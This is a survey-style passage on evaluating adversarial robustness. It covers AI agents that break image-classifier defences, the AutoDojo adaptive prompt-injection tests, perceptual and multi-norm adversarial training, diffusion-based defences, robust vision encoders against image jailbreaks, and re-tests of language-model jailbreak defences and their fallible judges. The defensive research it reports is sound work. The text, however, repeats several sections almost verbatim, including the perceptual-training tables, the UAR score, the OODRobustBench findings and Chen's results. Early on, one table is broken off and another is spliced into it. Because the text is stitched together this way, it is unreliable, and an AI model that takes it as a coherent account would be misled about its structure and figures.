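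One of the first two models broke more than twice as many real defences as the other, but an evaluator who had used only the simplified set would have rated them almost equal.

Carlini and colleagues also recorded where an earlier agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got stuck. It got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and a full PGD attack on 11. Most failures therefore came before the attack, while the agent was dealing with complicated code or steps that blocked the gradient. None of the models tested at that stage broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

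The 37% may be closer to the highest possible score than it appears, because some defences in the set may really be robust and no attacker could break those. Under the benchmark's rule, Mądry and colleagues' network would narrowly count as unbroken, because AutoAttack leaves it with 44.0% accuracy and half its clean accuracy is 43.6%. Breaking a defence in this benchmark does not prove that the original is broken, since the researchers may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defences. The models' training data may also have included published attacks on several of the defences, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not noticeably help it.

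These scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Later models are much better at working with large and unfamiliar codebases, which was the main obstacle, so 37% is probably well below what an agent could achieve at the end of 2026.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection with automated attacks that adapt to the defence. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attacks got through all of those five except Progent. Defences that restrict the system around the model generally held up better than the others.

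*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents now also write new attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 earlier ones in white-box tests on language models.

### Requiring an AI attacker

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. Evaluators could now set a higher minimum by requiring that an AI agent read the defence's code and try to break the defence. Such an agent can replace a blocked gradient or change the loss to suit the defence, which AutoAttack cannot do. This would be affordable, since the early agents in Carlini and colleagues' study cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. A separate program can easily check a claimed success by measuring the size of each change to the input and running the defended model on the result.

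An agent's failure to break a defence is hard to interpret, because the defence may be robust, or the agent may have been unable to run the code or given up too early. The agents in *Claudini* did significantly worse without a library of earlier attacks to work from, so a defence may survive only because breaking it requires a new idea. Results would also change with each new model, so a defence that passed in 2025 might fail the same procedure a year later. Keeping the old agent for comparison would create another fixed benchmark that researchers could overfit to.

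It makes sense to require a defence to withstand an AI attacker, but withstanding one does not permanently establish that the defence is robust. Evaluators should report which model they used, how long it ran and how many attempts it made. They should also test the same agent on a deliberately weakened copy of the defence, written in the same code. If the agent cannot break the weakened copy, its failure to break the original is almost no evidence of robustness.

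It passes two images through a neural network, rescales the signals in each layer, and joins them into one long list φ. The distance between the images is then

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert \phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

A warp, a colour shift and a little noise can have similar LPIPS distances even when their L2 sizes differ greatly. To check whether LPIPS matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven types of attack, the share of people who noticed a difference correlated at 0.94 with the LPIPS distance computed using AlexNet, an early image classifier.

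Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training that uses this distance to limit how much an attack can change an image. It can use the network's own layers or a separate AlexNet to measure the distance. The next table compares both versions against a network trained on all four conventional attacks, using CIFAR-10. The "recolouring" attack shifts an image's colours, and the final column gives results for a perceptual attack that Laidlaw and colleagues designed to be stronger than the one used in training.

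| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst of all four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own layers | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

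The perceptual networks matched or beat a network trained on all four attacks, although they had trained on none of them and took about a quarter of the training time. Laidlaw and colleagues added an attack on JPEG-compressed images for ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, and measured union accuracy over five attack types. It was 32.5% with perceptual training, 12.3% with L2 training and 0.5% with L-infinity training.

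This is real protection against attacks missing from the training, but those attacks were similar to the ones used in training. The paper describes L-infinity, L2 and spatial changes as nearly contained in the perceptual threat model, and the perceptual attack also succeeded on almost every image where the L2 or spatial attack did. The comparison does not include a visible, sticker-like patch, which lies outside the threat model.

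The more serious problem is in the last column, which measures robustness within the threat model that the training was meant to cover. The best network's accuracy there is 9.8%, and the corresponding figure on ImageNet-100 is 2.4%. An attacker limited to changes that people mostly don't notice would still beat these networks nearly every time. The four narrower attacks miss these failures because they don't search the kinds of changes that cause them.

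Chen and colleagues report 75.7% accuracy against L-infinity attacks, 82.0% against L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, and 89.5% against spatial attacks.

The 89.5% accuracy under the spatial attack is suspicious because the same classifier scores 89.9% on clean images, so the attack did almost nothing. A simpler version of the classifier, without the preliminary shift, scored 93.55% both with and without the attack. The attack therefore failed on all 479 images that this version classified correctly, although L-infinity attacks reduce its accuracy to 35.9%. Diffusion models may be unaffected by small warps, but when an attack never succeeds, the attack itself is more often broken. The standard check is to raise the attack's budget until accuracy falls.

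For an attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy that adversarial training against A itself achieves at that size. Here is an invented example:

| Attack size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
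|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model being tested | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 250 |
Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100 and found that heavier L-infinity training eventually backfired:

| L-infinity size in training | No attack | Score on L-infinity | Mean score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
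| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A developer who looked only at L-infinity results would choose the network trained at 16/255, although the one trained at 4/255 was better against everything else and on clean images. Some L-infinity training was still much better than none. The best L2-trained network did better, with a mean of 50.7. Training on L2 and L-infinity together gave a mean of 50.9 but doubled the computation. Networks that had trained on the attack they faced generally scored above 80, so much higher scores were possible.

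Some of the robustness came without adversarial training. AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each training image, raised the mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 with no loss of clean accuracy. Increasing the training data about a thousandfold, to a billion images, added less than six points.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024) later rebuilt ImageNet-UA around eighteen new attacks. The rewritten paper also replaced the score with Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy. Any average over attacks makes defences look stronger than they are, though, because a real attacker would pick the attack that works. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a broad benchmark in which the best defence had 3.3% accuracy on the attack it handled worst, and argues on that basis for defences that developers can update after deployment.

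In Maini and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network had 66.0% accuracy on this test, one trained on L-infinity attacks had 75.0%, and one trained on L2 attacks had 82.7%. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that adversarial training helped, but their ordinary network scored 21.8%, 44 points lower than Maini and colleagues' on what should be the same test, so comparisons within each paper are safer than comparisons between them.

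These figures measure accuracy on corrupted images that nobody has attacked. A network that classifies foggy images accurately might still lose its resistance to attacks on them. OODRobustBench, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), measures this resistance by attacking images from 23 shifted datasets, which include both corrupted and newly collected images. It also tests six threat models that the networks weren't trained for. Li and colleagues applied it to 706 robust models, in about 60,700 evaluations.

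Robust accuracy fell severely under these shifts. Models with higher robust accuracy on the original test images tended to have higher robust accuracy on the shifted ones, and the relationship was roughly linear. Croce and colleagues had seen the same tendency on a smaller set of CIFAR-10 variants. Someone choosing between two adversarially trained networks can therefore usually use their order on the ordinary leaderboard to predict their order on new data.

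Li and colleagues also extended the line to the highest scores that current methods might reach on the original images, and concluded that these methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness under shift. To achieve it, a method would have to be more robust under shift than the line predicts from its score on the original images.

I would trust such a line less for new attacks than for new datasets, and less again for unusual defences. — 

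## Experiments with attacks, datasets and models not used in training

Adversarial training has held up better than other image defences when other researchers re-tested it, but most of those re-tests changed images in the same way as the training did. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained copies of one network on CIFAR-10, each against a different attack, and ran the other attacks on every copy. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) tabulated the results beside those of their own defence. The L-infinity budget was 8/255 and the L2 budget was 1, twice the L2 budget that RobustBench uses. The spatial attack, StAdv, moves pixels small distances instead of adding noise to them.

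| Attack used in training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |

Training against L2 attacks carries over to L-infinity attacks much better than the reverse. The geometry of the budgets probably explains most of this difference. An L2 budget of 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, allows every number to change by about 4.6/255, so L2 training covers more than half of the L-infinity attacker's range. The same budget also lets an attacker change four numbers by half the pixel range each, and L-infinity training includes no changes nearly that large.

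Spatial distortions have little in common with either. Moving a sharp edge by a fraction of a pixel can change the values along it by far more than 8/255. A noise attack can't change the edge by more than its budget, but it can add a faint pattern to a patch of plain sky, where moving pixels around changes almost nothing. The network trained on spatial attacks was no more robust to noise than an undefended network.

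Better adversarial training hasn't closed the gap between accuracy against the attacks used in training and accuracy against other attacks. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested a much stronger L-infinity-trained network from 2023, which had learned from both real and synthetic images. Its accuracy was 70.9% against L-infinity attacks and 2.9% against the spatial attack.

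### Training on several norms at once

The obvious remedy is to train against more than one attack. Tramèr and Boneh had run several attacks separately and trained either on their average loss or on whichever attack did most damage to each image. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the attacks into a single search called multi steepest descent. At every step, the search makes three candidate images from the current one, using an L-infinity, an L2 and an L1 move, and projects each back into its own budget. The candidate with the highest loss becomes the starting point for the next step. An L1 move can therefore build on an earlier L-infinity move, and the result always lies within at least one of the three budgets.

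Maini and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of 0.03 in L-infinity (about 8/255), 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, using several attacks for each norm. The last column gives union accuracy.

| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst of three separate attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
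| Average of three separate attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with L-infinity training, the merged search loses less than three points of accuracy against L-infinity attacks and triples union accuracy. But its training included all three norms in the table, so the result provides little evidence about robustness to a fourth threat. It does show that one network can learn to resist several known threats together, despite the conflict that Tramèr and Boneh proved for their toy data.

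An appendix to the paper contains a small held-out test. Maini and colleagues left L2 attacks out of the training on MNIST, and accuracy under an L2 attack fell by only two points. They write that there is no principled reason to expect protection beyond the attacks used in training. This test is very mild, though, because of how the attack budgets overlap. The budgets were 0.3 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1. Suppose an L2 attacker changes a set of pixels by equal amounts. A change to 25 pixels or fewer fits within the L1 budget, and a change to 45 or more fits within the L-infinity budget. Only a change to between 26 and 44 pixels would exceed both budgets used in training.

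The test also used only PGD, which is unreliable on this dataset. Maini and colleagues' own L-infinity-trained MNIST network had 68.8% accuracy under L2 PGD but 18.2% under an L2 attack that doesn't use gradients.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to train against every change that people can't see. No exact formula for human perception exists, so they used a stand-in called LPIPS. It passes two images through a neural network, rescales the signals in each layer, and joins them into one long list φ. The distance between the images is then

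$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert \phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

A warp, a colour shift and a little noise can have similar LPIPS distances even when their L2 sizes differ greatly. To check whether LPIPS matches human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven types of attack, the share of people who noticed a difference correlated at 0.94 with the LPIPS distance computed by AlexNet, an early image classifier.

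Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training that uses this distance to limit how much an attack can change an image. The distance can be computed with the layers of the network being trained or with a separate AlexNet. The next table compares both versions on CIFAR-10 with a network trained on four conventional attacks, one of which shifts the colours of an image. The final column shows results against a perceptual attack that is stronger than the fast version used in training.

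| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst of all four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own layers | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

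The perceptual networks beat a network trained on all four attacks, even though they had trained on none of them and took about a quarter of the training time. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues added an attack on the JPEG encoding and measured union accuracy over five attack types. Union accuracy was 32.5% with perceptual training, 12.3% with L2 training and 0.5% with L-infinity training.

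This is real protection against attacks not used in training, but those attacks were not very different from the training attacks. The paper describes L-infinity, L2 and spatial changes as nearly contained in the perceptual threat model, and almost every image on which the L2 or spatial attack fooled the model was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. The comparison does not include a sticker-like patch, which lies outside that threat model because people can see it.

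The more serious problem is in the last column, which measures robustness inside the threat model that the training aimed to cover. The best network scores 9.8% there, and the best on ImageNet-100 scores 2.4%. An attacker limited to changes that people mostly don't notice would still fool these networks nearly every time, and most of these failures don't show up under the four narrower attacks.

### Making the loss equal across attacks

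Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, borrowed a method from research on changing data. Risk extrapolation treats each training attack as a separate source of data and penalises the network for doing much worse on one than on another. For a set of attacks D with losses L_D, training minimises

$$\operatorname{mean}_{D}(L_D)+\beta\,\operatorname{Var}_{D}(L_D)$$

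Suppose one network has losses of 1.0, 1.0 and 2.5 on three attacks, and another has 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. The first has the lower average, 1.5 against 1.6. But its losses have a variance of 0.5, against less than 0.01 for the second, so with β = 1 the method ranks the second higher. The hope is that a network with no weak spot among known attacks will have fewer among unknown ones.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues trained on clean images and on images attacked with L-infinity PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. The held-out attacks included AutoAttack, PGD in L1 and L2, and stronger settings of the training attacks. They also ran the spatial and recolouring attacks separately.

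| Training | No attack | Union accuracy | Spatial | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity PGD | 80.8% | 16.9% | 12.1% | 50.5% |
| Average of the training attacks | 80.0% | 14.2% | 4.0% | 24.5% |
| The same, with risk extrapolation | 76.8% | 23.5% | 31.8% | 63.5% |
| Multi steepest descent | 78.6% | 16.5% | 17.6% | 56.0% |
| The same, with risk extrapolation | 77.4% | 19.6% | 22.7% | 58.2% |

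Adding attacks to the training mix without the penalty made the network less accurate against spatial distortion than plain L-infinity training did. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 4.0% to 31.8%. Spatial distortion is very different from any attack used in training, so this is some of the better evidence that a training method can help against unfamiliar attacks.

The union figures are harder to accept because Ibrahim and colleagues left out a stronger version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, whose settings they considered too strong. The best network in the table had 5.3% accuracy under this attack, so including it would have lowered the union accuracy from 23.5% to 5.3% or less. The MNIST union also omits an attack, PGD with a budget of 0.4 instead of the usual 0.3. Risk extrapolation raised union accuracy on MNIST from 3.4% to 25.9%, but the same network had 4.0% accuracy under the omitted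 attack.

Excluding an attack is reasonable if it changes images so much that people would misread them. Ibrahim and colleagues instead call an attack overtuned if it leaves negligible accuracy, a rule that would exclude any attack that thoroughly beats the defence. The improvement over other training methods is probably real, because all of them faced the same attacks, but the absolute level of robustness depends heavily on where the evaluator sets the cutoff for excluding attacks.

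### Diffusion models as a defence

DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues, never trains on attacks, so it can't overfit to particular ones. It relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure adds enough random noise to the incoming image to swamp a small adversarial pattern, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. An ordinary classifier labels the cleaned image. If DiffPure adds too little noise, the attack survives, but if it adds too much, the diffusion model may generate a different object.

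Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had 70.0% accuracy against L-infinity attacks, 70.9% against L2 attacks and 55.0% against spatial attacks, with the same attack budgets as Laidlaw and colleagues. On those figures, DiffPure was more accurate against each of the three types of attack than the network specialised for it.

Measuring them was difficult because the cleaning takes many steps, and storing the intermediate results of every step, the simplest way to get an exact gradient, uses too much memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and is accurate only if the numerical errors stay small. Chen and colleagues instead saved some intermediate results and recomputed the rest, which gives the exact gradient. They ran 200 steps of PGD with a large step size, averaging ten gradients at each step to reduce the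 effect of the random noise.

| Attack and budget | Original claim | Re-test, noise level 0.1 | Re-test, noise level 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 71.3% | 44.5% | 40.6% |
| L2, 0.5 | 80.6% | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| Spatial, 0.05 | 55.0% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

The L-infinity result was about 27 points lower than originally claimed. The results in the spatial row are not directly comparable, because the original one used a different classifier after the cleaning step, though that alone seems unlikely to explain a drop of 42 points. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the L2 test at a budget of 1, which produced the 70.9% figure. All of these tests used 512 images, so their results are uncertain by about two percentage points either way.

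DiffPure's true accuracy could be well below the 44.5% found in the re-test. Chen and colleagues' measurements suggested averaging 640 gradients per step to remove the randomness, but they averaged only ten to save computation.

Chen and colleagues' own method, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, does not need the separate classifier. It uses a diffusion model that has learned to remove noise from images of a given class, such as cats or ships. The method first shifts the image by up to 8/255 in a direction that makes it more probable under the diffusion model. It then adds noise, has the model predict that noise under each of the ten labels, and picks the label with the smallest prediction error. They report 75.7% accuracy against L-infinity attacks, 82.0% against L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, and 89.5% against spatial attacks.

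The 89.5% is suspect because the same classifier has 89.9% accuracy on clean images, so the spatial attack did almost nothing. A simpler version, without the preliminary shift, scored 93.55% both with and without the attack, which means the attack failed on all 479 images that this version had classified correctly. L-infinity attacks reduce the same version's accuracy to 35.9%. Diffusion models may be robust to small warps, but it is also possible that the attack isn't working. The standard check is to raise the attack's budget until accuracy falls.

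The L-infinity result has better support, with one gap. The preliminary shift takes five steps, and computing an exact gradient through all five needs too much memory. Chen and colleagues therefore used an approximation for the full defence, the stand-in technique from the 2018 re-tests. They compared it with the exact gradient on a one-step version, where the exact gradient gave 69.5% and the approximation gave 69.9%. The approximation could easily be less accurate over five steps than over one.

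### The Unforeseen Attack Robustness score

An accuracy of 20% on a held-out attack could mean that the defence is poor or that the attack is so strong that no defence does better. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, proposed a score that helps to separate the two by comparing a model with networks that had the advantage of training on the attack. For an attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆:

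$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy that adversarial training against A itself achieves at that size. Take an invented example:

| Attack size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
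| Model under test | 80% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 250 |
| Trained on the attack | 85% | 80% | 75% | 65% | 55% | 40% | 400 |

The score is 100 × 250/400, or 62.5. A score of 100 would mean that the model did as well as if its developer had known about the attack in advance, which in this example is an average accuracy of only 67%. Testing the smallest size alone would have put the model at 94% of the informed defence's accuracy, and testing the largest alone would have put it at 12.5%.

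OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of work by Kang and colleagues, warns that testing too narrow a range of attack sizes can reverse the conclusions about a defence. In one of their examples, a network trained on L2 attacks seems to resist an elastic warping attack at small sizes but fails at large ones. Kang and colleagues start at the largest size that a network trained on attacks handles about as well as clean images. They stop once such a network's accuracy falls below 25% or the images start to confuse people.

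ImageNet-UA, the benchmark built on this score, averages it over six attacks that Kang and colleagues ask developers not to train on. They are L1 noise, elastic warping, changes to the JPEG encoding, and artificial fog, snow and "Gabor" noise patterns, all optimised to mislead the network. Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100 and found that heavier L-infinity training eventually backfired:

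| L-infinity size in training | No attack | Score on L-infinity | Mean score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A developer who looked only at L-infinity results would choose the network trained at 16/255, although the one trained at 4/255 does better on clean images and on the unseen attacks overall. L-infinity training helps a lot compared with none. The best L2-trained network did better, with a mean score of 50.7. Training on both L2 and L-infinity doubled the computation and raised the mean only to 50.9. The best network on each individual attack scored above 80, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

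Some robustness to attacks not used in training came without adversarial training. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each training image, raised mean accuracy under these attacks from 13.2% to 23.2% without reducing accuracy on clean images. Increasing the training data about a thousandfold, to a billion images, raised mean accuracy under attack by less than six points.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024) later rebuilt ImageNet-UA with eighteen new attacks and a new score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy. Any average over attacks overstates a defence's robustness, though, because a real attacker would pick the attack that works. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, cite a broad benchmark in which the best defence had 3.3% accuracy on the worst attack, and argue on that basis for defences that developers can update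 after deployment.

### When an attack is really unseen

An attack left out of training can still be an easy test. If a network was trained against L-infinity noise of up to 8/255, testing it with noise of 4/255 only measures robustness within the original threat model, because the training already covered every change of that size.

A held-out attack can also be too weak to separate good defences from bad ones. In Maini and colleagues' results, an L-infinity-trained network had 57.3% accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, only 4.3 points below an L2-trained one. In Laidlaw and colleagues' results, where the budget was 1, the L-infinity-trained network had 19.2% accuracy and the L2-trained one had 47.8%, a gap of 28.6 points. The networks and attacks differ between the two papers, but doubling the budget probably accounts for most of the change. Chen and colleagues tested L2 transfer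 only at 0.5, so the high L2 figures in their comparison are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear.

Developers can also use an attack to choose a defence's settings without training on it. For DiffPure, the best noise level was 0.075 for L-infinity attacks, 0.1 for L2 attacks and 0.15 for spatial ones. Nie and colleagues used a single value, 0.125, in their test of unseen threats. If they had picked the best value for each attack, the attacks would no longer have been unseen. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise used only the training attacks to decide when to stop training.

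A published benchmark slowly loses its value because researchers who know its attacks, such as elastic warps and adversarial snow, may drop ideas that do badly against them, even if they never train on them. The most convincing test would use an attack that someone else invents after the defence is finished.

A result on a held-out attack is most informative when the attack permits changes that the training attacks do not and sharply lowers the accuracy of networks that haven't trained on it. It also helps if a network trained on the attack does reasonably well, since this shows that defending against it is possible. Spatial distortion meets these conditions for a network trained on L-infinity noise.

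### New datasets

Deployed classifiers also receive pictures unlike their training images, even without an attacker. Researchers often test this on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test set with blur, noise and similar corruptions added. In Maini and colleagues' tests, an ordinary network had 66.0% accuracy on it, one trained on L-infinity attacks had 75.0%, and one trained on L2 attacks had 82.7%. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that adversarial training helped, but their ordinary network scored only 21.8%. Because the two ordinary networks differ by 44 points on what should be the same test, comparisons within each paper are safer than comparisons between them.

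These figures measure accuracy on corrupted but unattacked images. A network might classify foggy images accurately but lose its robustness to attacks on them. OODRobustBench, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), measures robust accuracy on changed data directly by attacking images under 23 kinds of dataset shift. It also tests networks against six threat models not used in their training. Li and colleagues ran about 60,700 evaluations on 706 robust models.

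Robustness fell severely under these shifts, but models with higher robust accuracy on the original data still tended to have higher robust accuracy on the shifted data, and the relationship was roughly linear. Croce and colleagues had seen the same tendency on a smaller set of CIFAR-10 variants. The ordinary leaderboard is therefore a fair guide to which of two adversarially trained networks will be more robust on new data, but not to how robust it will be.

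Li and colleagues also used the line to predict how far present methods could go, and concluded that these methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness under shift. To achieve it, a new method would have to be more robust under shift than the line predicts.

Such a line is less useful for comparing how different kinds of training hold up against new attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues' L-infinity-trained network scores 49.0% on L-infinity attacks, compared with 30.2% for their perceptually trained network, but only 4.8% on spatial attacks, compared with 46.4%. A correlation can be strong across hundreds of models that mostly share one training method and still fail for models trained differently, which are of most interest here.

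### New architectures and reused image encoders

A training method that works for one architecture may fail on another. Ibrahim and colleagues repeated multi steepest descent on MNIST with a plain three-layer network instead of the convolutional one that Maini and colleagues had used. Accuracy under L-infinity PGD was 19.3%, compared with 62.7% in the original paper, and fell to 1.5% under AutoAttack, which did not exist when the original tests were run. Ibrahim and colleagues used the original code, and changing the learning schedule didn't help much. On CIFAR-10, with the original architecture, the method reached 45.8% under L-infinity PGD, close to the 48.0% that Maini and colleagues had reported.

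Which of the simpler training methods works better also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, training on the worst of three attacks gave a union accuracy of 42.1%, compared with 34.9% for training on their average. On CIFAR-10, training on the average did better, with 40.6% compared with 34.9%.

Developers can also reuse a robust network as a part of something larger. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, contain a separately trained image encoder, often CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned this encoder so that its output for an attacked image stays close to the original encoder's output for the clean one:

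$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert \phi_\theta(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{original}}(x)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The training needs no labels. Because the new encoder's outputs stay close to the old one's, it can replace the old one in an already trained vision-language model without retraining the rest. Schlarmann and colleagues found that the new encoder stopped attacks that slightly alter an image to make the model write text chosen by the attacker.

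In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) started with image classifiers already adversarially trained on very large datasets, then trained a language model to work with them. These encoders were roughly twice as robust as earlier robust encoders in captioning, and one and a half times as robust in answering questions. They also performed better against images designed to jailbreak the model. The robustness they learned from classifying objects carried over to tasks they were never trained on.

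These encoders still protect only against the original threat, small changes in pixel values. A jailbreak typed as text never passes through the encoder, and a good encoder should be able to read an instruction written legibly in the picture. Deployed products can still be vulnerable even to small changes, although robust encoders exist. In the 2026 experiments of Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, images prepared with ordinary PGD on public models fooled commercial systems in at least 22% of attempts.

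## Re-tests of language-model defences

In two re-tests from 2025, tailored attacks beat every language-model defence the researchers tried. Image defences had also mostly failed against attackers who knew how they worked. But re-tests are harder to run and interpret for language models than for image models, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as harm and partly because automatic attacks on text are much weaker.

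### From images to language

Image researchers can check an attack by confirming that it reduces accuracy to zero when its perturbation budget is unlimited. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that this check doesn't work for language models. Attacks on these models already have no budget limit, yet automatic attacks often fail even against undefended models, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. A low success rate may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor, and without this check evaluators lack the simplest way to tell which.

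Schwinn and colleagues also object that many tests do not separate what a developer trained a model to refuse from how well that training withstands attack. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A model without that training scores badly even when nobody is attacking it.

Schwinn and colleagues propose working on smaller problems with checkable answers. A benchmark could test only whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more easily than harm in general. Or researchers could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a particular trigger. They would then know that a successful input exists, so if an attack found none, the attack was too weak. Schwinn and colleagues also want academics to favour open models over commercial ones that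 change without notice, and to set up public leaderboards like those for images.

The main objection, which they discuss themselves, is that success on small problems may not carry over to real systems. People have jailbroken most leading models with simple rewordings that automatic attacks had missed. The hidden-key test also seems better suited to comparing attacks than defences, since a defence that protects one key might not stop a dangerous request. Still, better automatic attacks would make every other re-test more informative.

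Rando and colleagues are more pessimistic and argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Adversarial training works on images because PGD can find strong attacks quickly enough to run inside the training loop. Developers have no equally reliable search for text, so they train mostly on known attacks. A defence's side effects are also harder to evaluate, because a classifier has one accuracy figure but people use a language model for many different tasks. Safety tests alone are not enough, because a model that refused everything would pass them.

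Rando and colleagues argue that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including answers to a series of questions that each look innocent. This is their response to the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model need only avoid certain outputs and doesn't have to identify what an image shows. They accept that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks, but see little improvement against the worst ones.

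### Graders that make mistakes

Early jailbreak studies searched each reply for set phrases to decide whether the attack had worked. Most now use another language model, called a judge. Rando and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the content is harmless. A defence can also look nearly perfect because its output filter resembles the judge, so the filter blocks the replies the judge would mark as harmful and both miss the same harmful replies.

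*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges often performed close to chance on replies from robustness tests. Attacks can distort a model's writing, and a judge that works well on one model's replies may do worse on another's. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that judges could also be fooled, and that how easily depended heavily on the model used as the judge and the wording of the judge's instructions.

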